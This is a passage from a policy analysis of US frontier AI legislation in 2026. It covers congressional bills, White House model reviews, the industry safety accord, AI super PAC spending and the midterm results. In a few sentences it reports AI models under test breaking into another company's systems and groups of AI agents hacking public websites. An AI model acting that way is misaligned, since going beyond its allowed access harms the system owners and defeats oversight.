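| Jobs | Blumenthal, Hawley | Blumenthal's "biggest nightmare" in 2023 |
| States' freedom to legislate | Blackburn, Lummis, Cantwell, Schatz | Opposing the moratorium or the executive order |
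| Distrust of large technology companies | Hawley, Blackburn, Blumenthal | Blackburn's charge that they exploit "children, creators, and conservatives" |
| National security | Hawley, Blumenthal | The risk of weaponisation in their testing bill |
| Catastrophic risk | Hawley, Blumenthal | The provisions on loss of control in the same bill |

Republicans joined the coalition mainly because they distrusted the companies. Many conservatives believe that social media companies suppressed their speech during the pandemic and around elections, and the Associated Press found that this resentment turned them against the moratorium. Hawley has applied the same distrust to AI companies in several bills. In July 2025 he and Blumenthal proposed letting people sue over the use of their data and creative work to train AI (Senator Hawley's office, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working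 Americans to Sue Big Tech*, 2025).

Two of the reasons, states' rights and national security, can also count against federal rules. Someone who wants states to be free to legislate has a reason to oppose preemption, but no particular reason to want Congress to regulate. Hawley wants government testing for national security reasons, while Cruz fears that regulation will help China.

The influence of catastrophic risk on senators is the hardest to assess. The testing bill asks officials to study whether AI could escape human control or threaten humanity's existence, a threat that Blumenthal had linked to jobs when he questioned Altman in May 2023. Yet Hawley promoted the bill by citing national security, civil liberties and labour protections, as FedScoop reported, and Blumenthal cited infrastructure, labour markets and civil liberties. They may have thought that these reasons would persuade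 more colleagues. The state legislators behind the frontier laws were more direct. In September 2026, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) named catastrophe as the danger they wanted to prevent. Up to May 2026, the Senate's broadest agreement on binding AI rules was about children and chatbots, and a senator could support those rules without believing that AI might escape human control.

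## Why has Congress produced many AI safety bills and no general law?

In the summer of 2026, members of Congress went beyond chatbots and began writing detailed bills on frontier AI. By mid-September they had introduced dozens of AI bills, some to regulate the industry and others to help it grow (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Eleven had cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). By 6 December Congress had still not passed a general law on frontier AI.

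### The Obernolte-Trahan draft

On 4 June, House members Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act, according to the law firm DLA Piper's *US Federal*. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reports that the draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue. These developers would have to publish how they handle catastrophic risks, issue a safety report before deploying a new model, and report accidents to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office in the Commerce Department. Private auditors licensed by CAISI, called independent verification organisations, would look for safety incidents. Each violation could cost a developer $1 million.

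For three years, the draft would also stop states from regulating AI model development. Chip Roy, a conservative Republican from Texas, called preemption a "non-starter". Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", and the presidents of a teachers' union and a flight attendants' union called it a giveaway to the AI industry. Many companies wanted preemption, but NetChoice, an industry group, warned that the audits could expose trade secrets.

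In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) judged the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but thought its "sweeping" preemption would make it do more harm than good. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes the clause more narrowly, as aimed at state laws that specifically regulate model development. The federal duties resembled those in California and New York, so people in most other states would have gained protection. But even on the narrower reading, no state could have added stricter rules on development for three years.

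On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan, joined by two more Republicans and two more Democrats, introduced the part on frontier oversight as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The bill kept the independent audits. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, which supports this kind of auditing, argued in a statement on Capitol Releases that AI changes faster than any law can, and that a competitive market of verifiers could keep up. But if developers choose their own auditors, auditors competing for their business have a reason to be lenient, so the scheme would depend on CAISI revoking bad auditors' licences.

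### Incidents and warnings

Bullock dates the change in Washington's attitude to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented abilities in hacking and cyber defence. Trump administration officials had spent months dismissing concerns about AI's risks to national security, but then began to take them seriously. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models being tested had broken into another company's systems.

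Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, cites the OpenAI incident as one reason for the bill. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow them, suspend them or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, could order a system that can cause catastrophic harm to be slowed or shut down. Companies would also have to report incidents and preserve the evidence.

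The bill would give the government power to act in an emergency, but would not require anyone to test a model before release. A developer can switch off a model on its own servers, but cannot recall copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. Lieu's office also cited the AI Policy Institute's finding that 86% of voters wanted a guaranteed off switch.

In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026). Several other current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risks, and Congress responded within days, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wrote to congressional leaders to demand a vote on their 2025 bill for mandatory testing. They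 argued that recent hacks of public websites by groups of AI agents had "removed lingering doubts" about the danger.

Most of the proposals that gained attention that month were already public. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill was a year old, and Lieu, Obernolte and Trahan were promoting bills from July. This fits Kingdon's account of policy windows. Solender points out that the last Congress to pass several large bipartisan laws, on infrastructure, semiconductors and guns, did so after the pandemic and the attack on the Capitol of 6 January 2021. The AI incidents had done much less visible damage, which may be one reason they led to letters and bills more readily than votes.

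### The Senate talks

The most important negotiations were in the Senate, between Majority Leader John Thune, Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might introduce a bill as early as the following week.

The negotiators had not published a text, but aides and a lobbyist described it to Reuters, and *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarised Reuters' account. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The senators also discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that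 a developer was taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (*US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, Reuters, 2026).

This went further than Hawley and Blumenthal's bill, under which a model could go on sale even if it failed every test. But the senators had not settled how much power the government would have, and they disagreed about who would run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to test and verify models.

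The draft would also override state AI laws. On 16 September Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups wrote to Thune and the Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, to oppose this. They asked for safety standards set by the government, mandatory independent audits and freedom for states to go further than Congress. The signatories included Public Citizen, a progressive consumer group, and the Institute for Family Studies, which leans conservative. The moratorium of 2025 had also united opponents from both sides.

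By 29 September the talks had stalled. Cruz told Everett and Gold that the parties had not agreed on the bill and that any markup would have to wait for the lame-duck session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. Attempts to pass narrower bills, including Mark Warner's AI safety bill, by unanimous consent also failed.

### What the White House requires without a statute

While Congress debated, the Trump administration built its own system for reviewing AI models. In May, President Trump dropped a draft executive order hours before he was due to sign it, over concerns that it could slow American companies in their race with China, according to the legal journal Just Security. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) reported that the order he signed on 2 June asked companies for early access to their models and cut the review period from 90 days to 30.

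*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the order expressly creates no power to require licences or approval before release. A second article in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have required either without a statute, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt.

Within weeks, however, the government had restricted two leading models. It banned foreigners from using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to the Brennan Center (2026), and Lieu's office said the Commerce Department had used an export law to do so. On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first offer its GPT-5.6 models only to a few government-vetted organisations, according to Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026).

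*What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) treats both cases as proof that the order had in practice created a compulsory approval system. The OpenAI case is better evidence for this, because in the Anthropic case the government used an older law that was binding without the order. OpenAI's response suggests that a company may give in to official pressure even when the law doesn't require it to, because the government can hurt its business in other ways.

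In early August officials finished a framework for the reviews but did not publish it. Under the framework, the government asks for models before release only from American companies whose closed models match the best at hacking and cyber defence, and American companies' open models are exempt, according to Ramkumar (2026) in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. This probably covers OpenAI, Anthropic and Google but perhaps not Meta or SpaceX. Industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping the review would be risky, especially if someone later found a safety problem. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* therefore calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In mid-October the framework was still secret and it was unclear which models it covered, according to Conner (2026) in *The Many Open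 Questions*.

The administration's agreement with the companies on safety controls was more public. On 29 September, the day Everett and Gold reported the standstill in the Senate, Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed an accord at the White House. According to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026), the companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor and a committee of each company's board to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Its text states that it "may make sense" to turn these steps into law over time.

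The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies agreed them with the Super Intelligence Force, an administration task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. By 31 December each company is to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it should aim to hold a meeting of the board committee (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

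The auditors have no agreed date for finishing their work. The companies must also monitor how models behave in undefined "critical areas", and they face no clear penalty for missing a deadline, as Faisal (2026) reported in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. Some companies had already taken or promised several of these steps, according to Rugaber and colleagues. The accord mainly adds a shared list of steps and a timetable that outsiders can check.

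No general federal law therefore requires developers to get approval before releasing a frontier model, but a few leading companies submit their models for review under rules that are not public. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes this as case-by-case intervention that creates major uncertainty for the industry. This gives companies a reason to want a statute, because a published rule would specify which models need review and let companies challenge a refusal in court.

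### The bills in December

In the first week of December, members of Congress published two new frontier AI bills, and Trahan had revised a third. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The table adds the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026).

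| Bill | Regulator | Testing | Power to block | Liability | Preemption | Lead sponsors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | By government evaluators inside companies | Yes, for models that seem unacceptably dangerous | Developers liable when models harm third parties through unintended actions | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Beyer (Democrat), Jacobs (Democrat), Maloy (Republican) |
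| MONITOR Act | New regulator in the Commerce Department | By independent verifiers | Yes, every release of an advanced model needs approval | – | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Schiff (Democrat) |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | New regulator in the Commerce Department | By independent verifiers | Yes, but no binding federal safety standards | – | Leaves stronger state laws in place | Trahan (Democrat) |
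| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | New Department of Artificial Intelligence | – | Bans superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | – | – | Sanders (independent), Casar (Democrat) |

The MONITOR Act is the only one of the four that would create full licensing. Hashim and colleagues note that it would in effect put the administration's current practice into law.

They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three Commerce Department bills. Under it, evaluators would test models before companies used them, even internally. This matters because a developer can use a powerful model for its own research long before customers see it. The regulator could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require human oversight of the work, so it could in effect ban fully automated AI research. Casar has moved towards the same aim. In November, according to Reason, he called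 a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI a priority for the next Congress.

All three Commerce Department bills would let the government block a dangerous model, a power the British committee found missing in the UK. But only the SAFE AI Act has lead sponsors from both parties, and it has one Republican sponsor.

### Why none of them has passed

Preemption divided people who agreed on much else. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI supported the independent audits in the June draft but wanted states to keep taking the lead. Many companies wanted one national rule instead of many state ones. A bill that includes preemption loses the support of some safety groups and defenders of states' rights, but without it the industry has less reason to accept new duties.

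Dropping preemption has not yet produced a general law. The June draft had the support of three Republicans and three Democrats. None of the three Commerce Department bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. But Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking. He may have concerns beyond state laws, because the revised bill also lets the government block models, while the June draft relied mainly on disclosure and audits.

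The second dispute is over that power. Supporters of licensing often compare AI with medicines. According to the first Just Security article, this comparison may not hold because scientists can test a drug as a single compound with a known formula, while a frontier model consists of billions of numerical parameters. A regulator might therefore delay a harmless model or approve a dangerous one. The groups that wrote to Thune and Schumer replied that companies cannot be trusted to set their own safety rules. Legislators who accept that argument still have to choose between government and private testers, a choice that also divided the Senate negotiators.

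Cruz had a large say in the Senate because his committee oversees the Commerce Department, where all three December bills would place their regulator. He cancelled a markup before the August recess, saying that he wanted to focus on child safety. Other members have tried different departments, which tends to bring in different committees. Hawley and Blumenthal chose Energy, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would amend the Homeland Security Act. Solender reported that Lieu has privately suggested that Democrats create a bipartisan select committee on AI if they win the House.

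Cruz's influence in the Senate does not explain why bills stalled in the House after clearing committee. The Republican leadership controlled the agenda there, and Speaker Mike Johnson signalled in September that the chamber would not act on AI before the election. He said Congress should "not smother American innovation".

Johnson's position was close to the president's. Trump wrote in mid-September that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX", and on the day of the accord he promised never to "stifle" the technology. Supporters of a frontier bill would have to win him over or override his veto. In its March legislative framework, the White House did ask Congress to act on child safety, fraud and other subjects, according to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan* (2026). But Trump preferred voluntary terms for frontier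 models.

The Senate talks had stalled before he signed the accord, so it did not cause them to fail. But it may have made a law seem less urgent, since opponents could point to the audits companies had promised. It could also help supporters of a law later, because companies that already pay for outside auditors have less to lose if Congress requires audits.

Congress also had little time to settle these disputes. The House left in September for a six-week recess, just as the warnings from AI employees had raised interest in the bills, and the Senate negotiators put off any markup until after the election. The new bills appeared only a month before the end of the Congress. According to Hashim and colleagues, Democrats will control the next Congress, so Cruz will lose his chair. But sponsors will have to reintroduce their bills and begin again in committee. Even if Congress passed the SAFE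 AI Act this December, most of its duties would not apply for 18 months, until the middle of 2028, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

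## What have company money and the 2026 elections done to cross-party agreement?

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections, a total taken from a tracker run by the writer Molly White. Most of the money came from two networks, one that favors light regulation and one that favors stronger safeguards. Each network has an arm for Democrats and an arm for Republicans, so the dispute between the companies extends into both parties.

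### The two networks

Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with about $100 million. It wants a single national set of AI rules that would override state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose firm has invested in OpenAI, gave it $25 million each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Filings showed that the network had raised $50.8 million by the start of 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Leading the Future said it had raised $125 million over the same period, according to CNBC's *What AI companies want for the millions they’re spending on elections* (2026). The higher figure may include pledges.

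Its organisers copied Fairshake, a cryptocurrency super PAC that Andreessen and Horowitz's firm had also funded. According to the magazine The Argument, Fairshake paid for advertisements attacking politicians who opposed cryptocurrency or supporting their opponents. In 2024 it spent $40 million to defeat Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio. Congress later passed a major cryptocurrency law, which CNBC presents as a result of the spending.

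The rival network, Public First, supports tighter rules. Anthropic gave $20 million to its non-profit arm, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to block state AI laws without adequate federal safeguards, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Anthropic barred any use of the money for elections, according to Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026). Yet in the second quarter of 2026 the non-profit gave nearly $10 million to the network's Democratic super PAC, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. This may not have broken Anthropic's condition, because the non-profit has other donors. But it does not disclose them, and a large gift for public education frees other money for campaigns.

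The super PACs must name their donors. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million to Public First, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarises Sledge's analysis in The Intercept, reports that the Leading the Future network routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

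The networks' policies are closer than their advertisements suggest. CNBC found that both accept some guardrails and want to protect children online, and that they disagree most about preemption. But Brad Carson, who heads Public First Action, called preemption "a natural part of our constitutional order" if Washington adopts a comprehensive approach. Josh Vlasto, who co-leads Leading the Future, said the network supported New York's RAISE Act, though it did so only after the governor had persuaded legislators to weaken the reporting requirements and penalties. Both networks could therefore accept a federal law that overrides state laws, but they would disagree about how strict it should be, which is much the same question the Senate negotiators faced.

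### Why a win rate says little

By early July, 25 of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed had won their primaries, one had lost and two had yet to face voters. Public First Action had backed candidates in 11 races and won ten. The two rival networks can both have high win rates because they usually back candidates in different races, and because most of those candidates would have won anyway. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, says in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) that AI groups mostly back incumbents, who usually win.

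Safe races inflated Fairshake's win rate in 2026. A spokesman said the group had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Fairshake spent about half of its $154.5 million backing candidates who lost. The most expensive defeat was in Ohio, where the cryptocurrency industry as a whole spent $64 million trying to keep Brown from returning to the Senate.

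Cryptocurrency and AI groups also look less successful in the primaries when measured by money instead of races. According to White's *Election results*, the groups together achieved their aim in 80 of 88 primary contests, or 91%. But only 72% of their primary money was on the winning side, because they spent heavily on some of the races they lost.

A donation to a safe candidate may buy goodwill or reward a legislator for past votes, but it cannot show that voters responded to the donor's message. The AI groups gave voters few chances to respond in November. A few days before the election, Sledge calculated that only 5% of the groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future eventually spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left.

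### The fight over Alex Bores

The networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for an open seat in Manhattan. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, with advertisements warning of a "chaotic patchwork of state rules". Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and a super PAC launched by the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen added $3.3 million.

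On 23 June Bores finished second to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher had co-sponsored the same AI law and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

One reading is that the attack worked as a warning. Bores lost, and other politicians could conclude that they will face millions of dollars of hostile advertising if they lead a push for AI rules without the industry's agreement. Kovacevich and White both thought this warning mattered more to the super PACs than one seat in Congress. Public First needed a victory to show that it would protect politicians who wanted strict rules, but it did not get one.

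Others think the attack backfired. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, which campaigns for AI safety laws, told Axios (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future intervened and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that Leading the Future might have done better to support Bores, because Lasher, with his moratorium, could be worse for the industry, according to a news article republished by Encode AI.

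The result does not settle the dispute. Lasher was the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, so Bores might have lost even without the hostile advertising. Bores's rise in the polls is also hard to attribute to a backlash, because his allies spent more than twice as much as his opponents. Lasher and Bores had sponsored the same AI law, so the primary was a poor test of whether voters wanted such a law.

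If the attack frightened other politicians, the effect would be hard to observe, because it would mainly be that they didn't introduce bills. But members of Congress introduced several frontier AI bills in the following months. In Utah, the Republican Doug Fiefia won his state Senate race on the same day, after the White House had pressed him to drop an AI transparency bill. He had made AI money an issue in his campaign.

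The networks had also fought over an Illinois seat in March. Leading the Future's Democratic arm spent more than $1 million supporting Jesse Jackson Jr., and Public First's Democratic arm spent about $1 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). Jackson lost, but he was a former congressman who had pleaded guilty in a fraud scandal, so his defeat is also weak evidence of voters' views on AI.

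### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November and will take control in January 2027. They won at least 258 of the 435 House seats, their largest majority since 1992, according to the Associated Press's *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992* (2026). An early count in Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) gave them 53 Senate seats, including two held by independents.

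Republicans did badly in the competitive races where AI groups had spent money, whichever side of the AI debate had supported them. Most of the figures below come from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | AI groups' spending | November result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Darline Graham (Republican); $4.8 million by Stan's count | Graham lost |
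| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from Alliance for a Better Future for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques (Republican) in the primary | Marques lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in the primary; $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger rules, against her | Buckhout lost |
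| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | $263,000 from Public First for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in the primary | Ricketts won |

Six of these seven Republicans lost. Public First was on the winning side in Colorado and Nebraska and on the losing side in Alabama, as one would expect if the national swing to the Democrats decided most of these races. After the election, Public First called the results "a crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation. The table does not support that claim, because a Republican funded by Public First also lost. The table does suggest that AI money, on either side, had too little effect to offset the swing.

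The new majority will still need Republican votes. With 53 senators, Democrats would need seven Republicans to end a filibuster. Even if all 258 House Democrats and all 53 senators agreed, overriding a veto by President Trump would take at least 32 more votes in the House and 14 more in the Senate. But Democrats will choose the committee chairs and decide which bills get a markup. The election also removed Collins, a Republican who had crossed party lines on AI by co-sponsoring the amendment that deleted the moratorium on state laws.

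### Did AI change anyone's vote?

Two post-election findings seem to contradict each other. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that Brent Buchanan of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm, said AI was the least common answer, at 1%, when the firm asked voters what had driven their vote. But exit polls described in CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* found that AI data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters.

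The CBS News and Cygnal figures can both be true, because a voter may have many major factors but only one main reason. Before the election, the economy, health care and the war with Iran ranked far above AI. The CBS News figure shows that data centres mattered to many people, but Cygnal's is a better guide to how many votes AI decided.

Democrats probably benefited from opposition to data centres. The Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, which Republicans had long held, took a hard line against data centres, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Chow (2026) argues in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped the party win. A Hart Research exit poll gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among voters in battleground areas, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's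 *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). Climate Power, which published the poll, is a climate advocacy group.

But most opponents of data centres who voted for Democrats may have planned to do so anyway. CBS News found that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A better test would compare the swing in similar places with and without a planned data centre.

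Ballot measures let people vote on an issue without voting for a party, and those on data centres showed strong agreement. The side opposed to data centre development won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted or criticised development and rejected 13 that would have helped it. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said at a Newsweek webinar on 10 November that Democrats and Republicans had voted similarly in places that restricted data centres, as Mills reported. These local votes are weak evidence of opinion on federal testing of frontier models, though the Cygnal respondents also named AI companies among the industries they wanted Democrats to crack down on.

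### Companies that ask for regulation

Some leaders of frontier AI companies are asking for a law that would bind their own companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposed requiring developers to assess their models' risks, submit to outside testing and let evaluators into their offices. Under his proposal, the government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In September, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported Amodei's call for a slowdown, but that did not commit them to each of these rules.

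The companies' political spending is less consistent. According to the article republished by Encode AI, OpenAI has begun to support stricter state safety laws and mandatory federal reviews of the most advanced models, while its president, Brockman, helps fund a network that opposes strict rules. His donations are his own, and the company declined to comment on the network. In October, Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working, Stan reported. Anthropic's donations match its public position more closely, though it could both believe in a law and expect to gain from it.

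Lobbying will continue after the election. OpenAI, Meta, Nvidia and Google's parent company, Alphabet, spent a combined $50.9 million lobbying Congress in 2025, according to figures from the non-profit Issue One in the WYSU report. Anthropic spent $1.56 million in the first quarter of 2026, more than four times as much as a year earlier, and OpenAI spent $1.02 million, nearly twice as much. These totals do not show what the lobbyists asked for. Nick Penniman, Issue One's founder, suspects that some company leaders want regulation in name only. At the same Newsweek webinar, he summed up their message as "You can regulate us, set rules for us, but don't really."

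David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, made nearly the opposite complaint. He called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). This means regulation that serves the industry it is supposed to control. Large companies can afford tests, evaluators and lawyers more easily than small ones, so strict rules may protect them from new competitors. Regulators may also depend on the leading companies for expertise, because few people elsewhere know how frontier models work. A compulsory wait could also help whichever company is ahead at the start.

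In response to the complaint about small companies, supporters of regulation can reasonably point out that a law can exempt them, as the draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan did with its revenue threshold. The costs would then fall on the companies asking for the law. People with no stake in Anthropic also want rules, including most voters and the state legislators who wrote the frontier laws.

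An exemption does not remove the worry about expertise, since the large companies could still influence the tests. But the same worry applies to the lighter federal law that Leading the Future prefers, which would override stricter state laws, because an industry can gain from a weak rule as well as from a strict one. A chief executive's support for the bill would be weaker evidence of regulatory capture than who writes the standards, who pays the auditors and whether the regulator has its own experts.

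### Is AI becoming a party issue?

Most people have little time to study AI bills, so they often rely on elite cues, the positions taken by politicians they trust. In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller argued that voters who follow politics tend to move in the same direction when leaders of both parties agree, and divide along party lines when those leaders disagree. Opinion can therefore split without new evidence about the policy.

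Issue ownership can cause the leaders to disagree in the first place. If voters think one party handles AI better, that party gains by campaigning on it, and the other has less reason to help pass a law that its rival will get credit for. It may gain more by changing the subject or attacking the law as something only its opponents want. Alliance for a Better Future tried this kind of attack in Kansas, with an advertisement that promoted AI but warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit". The Republican it supported lost, but such a message could still lead Republican voters to associate AI rules with the left.

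In September 2026, polls disagreed about which party had the advantage on AI. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on the issue among 1,074 likely voters. Days earlier, a New York Times/Siena poll had found slightly more trust in Republicans to handle AI, according to Rothschild's (2026) *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*. These results suggest that many voters had no settled view of which party was better on AI. They were surer about regulation, which 64% wanted in the Rasmussen survey, up from 61% in March.

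Another survey that month, *Trump and AI*, asked 1,007 likely voters about AI policy and the president. Safety mattered more than innovation to 80% of Democrats and 73% of Republicans, but only 4% of Democrats approved of how Trump was handling AI, compared with 40% of Republicans. Agreement on policy alongside disagreement about the president is what one would expect early in a partisan split. However, a president's supporters usually rate him higher than his opponents do on any subject, so these results do not prove that a split has begun.

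Sponsorship has moved further towards the Democrats. They lead all of the frontier bills of early December, and Celeste Maloy is the only Republican among the lead sponsors. Timing may be part of the reason, because Democrats expected to control the next Congress and had most to gain from publishing their plans. In *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, Trahan (2026) argues that the midterms were a vote for AI guardrails and that her party cannot wait until 2028 to deliver them. That is a generous reading of the result, because AI ranked low among voters' reasons. But if Democrats believe it, they will try to make AI regulation their party's issue.

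Democratic primary voters may also make a deal with Republicans harder. *美 민주 지지자들, 차기 대선 주자에 'AI 기업 거리두기' 요구* (박, 2026), a Korean report on an Axios story, describes a Hart Research poll of 3,011 likely Democratic primary voters in six early-voting states, taken around election day. In the poll, 83% wanted the party's next presidential nominee to refuse campaign money from AI companies, 88% wanted a promise to pass a comprehensive AI law in the first year, and 76% wanted states to keep the power to regulate AI alongside the federal government. A candidate who adopted all of these positions would find it hard to offer Republicans federal preemption of state AI laws in return for safety rules. The pro-regulation group Who Decides presented the poll at a Democratic meeting it held on AI, so the poll came from people who want the issue to matter.

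Steve Scalise, the Republican House majority leader, told CNBC in July that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do". Yet some of the strictest proposals have Republican sponsors. Josh Hawley wrote the testing bill with a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran did the same with the AI Kill Switch Act. Moran also made a case for safety rules to his own party in *Republicans can help America win the AI race safely*, part of the same Transformer series as Trahan's essay. The title presents them as a way to compete with other countries, which gives Republicans a reason to support them without adopting the Democrats' language. Moran, Maloy and Hawley are only three legislators, but their support makes it harder to describe AI safety as a Democratic cause.

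Public agreement on the policies has lasted better than agreement on the politicians. Majorities in both parties told pollsters in October that they wanted more regulation, though Democrats were keener. In December, Transformer published a poll on the 2028 election, which mainly found that voters want the next president to support an AI slowdown. A national result like this suggests demand, but to tell whether the parties are moving apart, pollsters would need to ask the same question repeatedly and track the gap between them.

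The presidential campaign will test this agreement. *Where the candidates stand on AI* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the front-runners have already taken clearly different positions, and OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, predicts in *Special Edition* (Lehane, 2026) that AI will be the top issue of 2028. More attention would give voters more cues from politicians, but those cues need not all divide the parties. *Trump and AI* found that 42% of Republicans were unsure what they thought of the president's AI policy, so many of them could still follow a Republican who favoured binding rules.

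## How did UK politicians come to favour AI oversight, and why is there no government AI bill?

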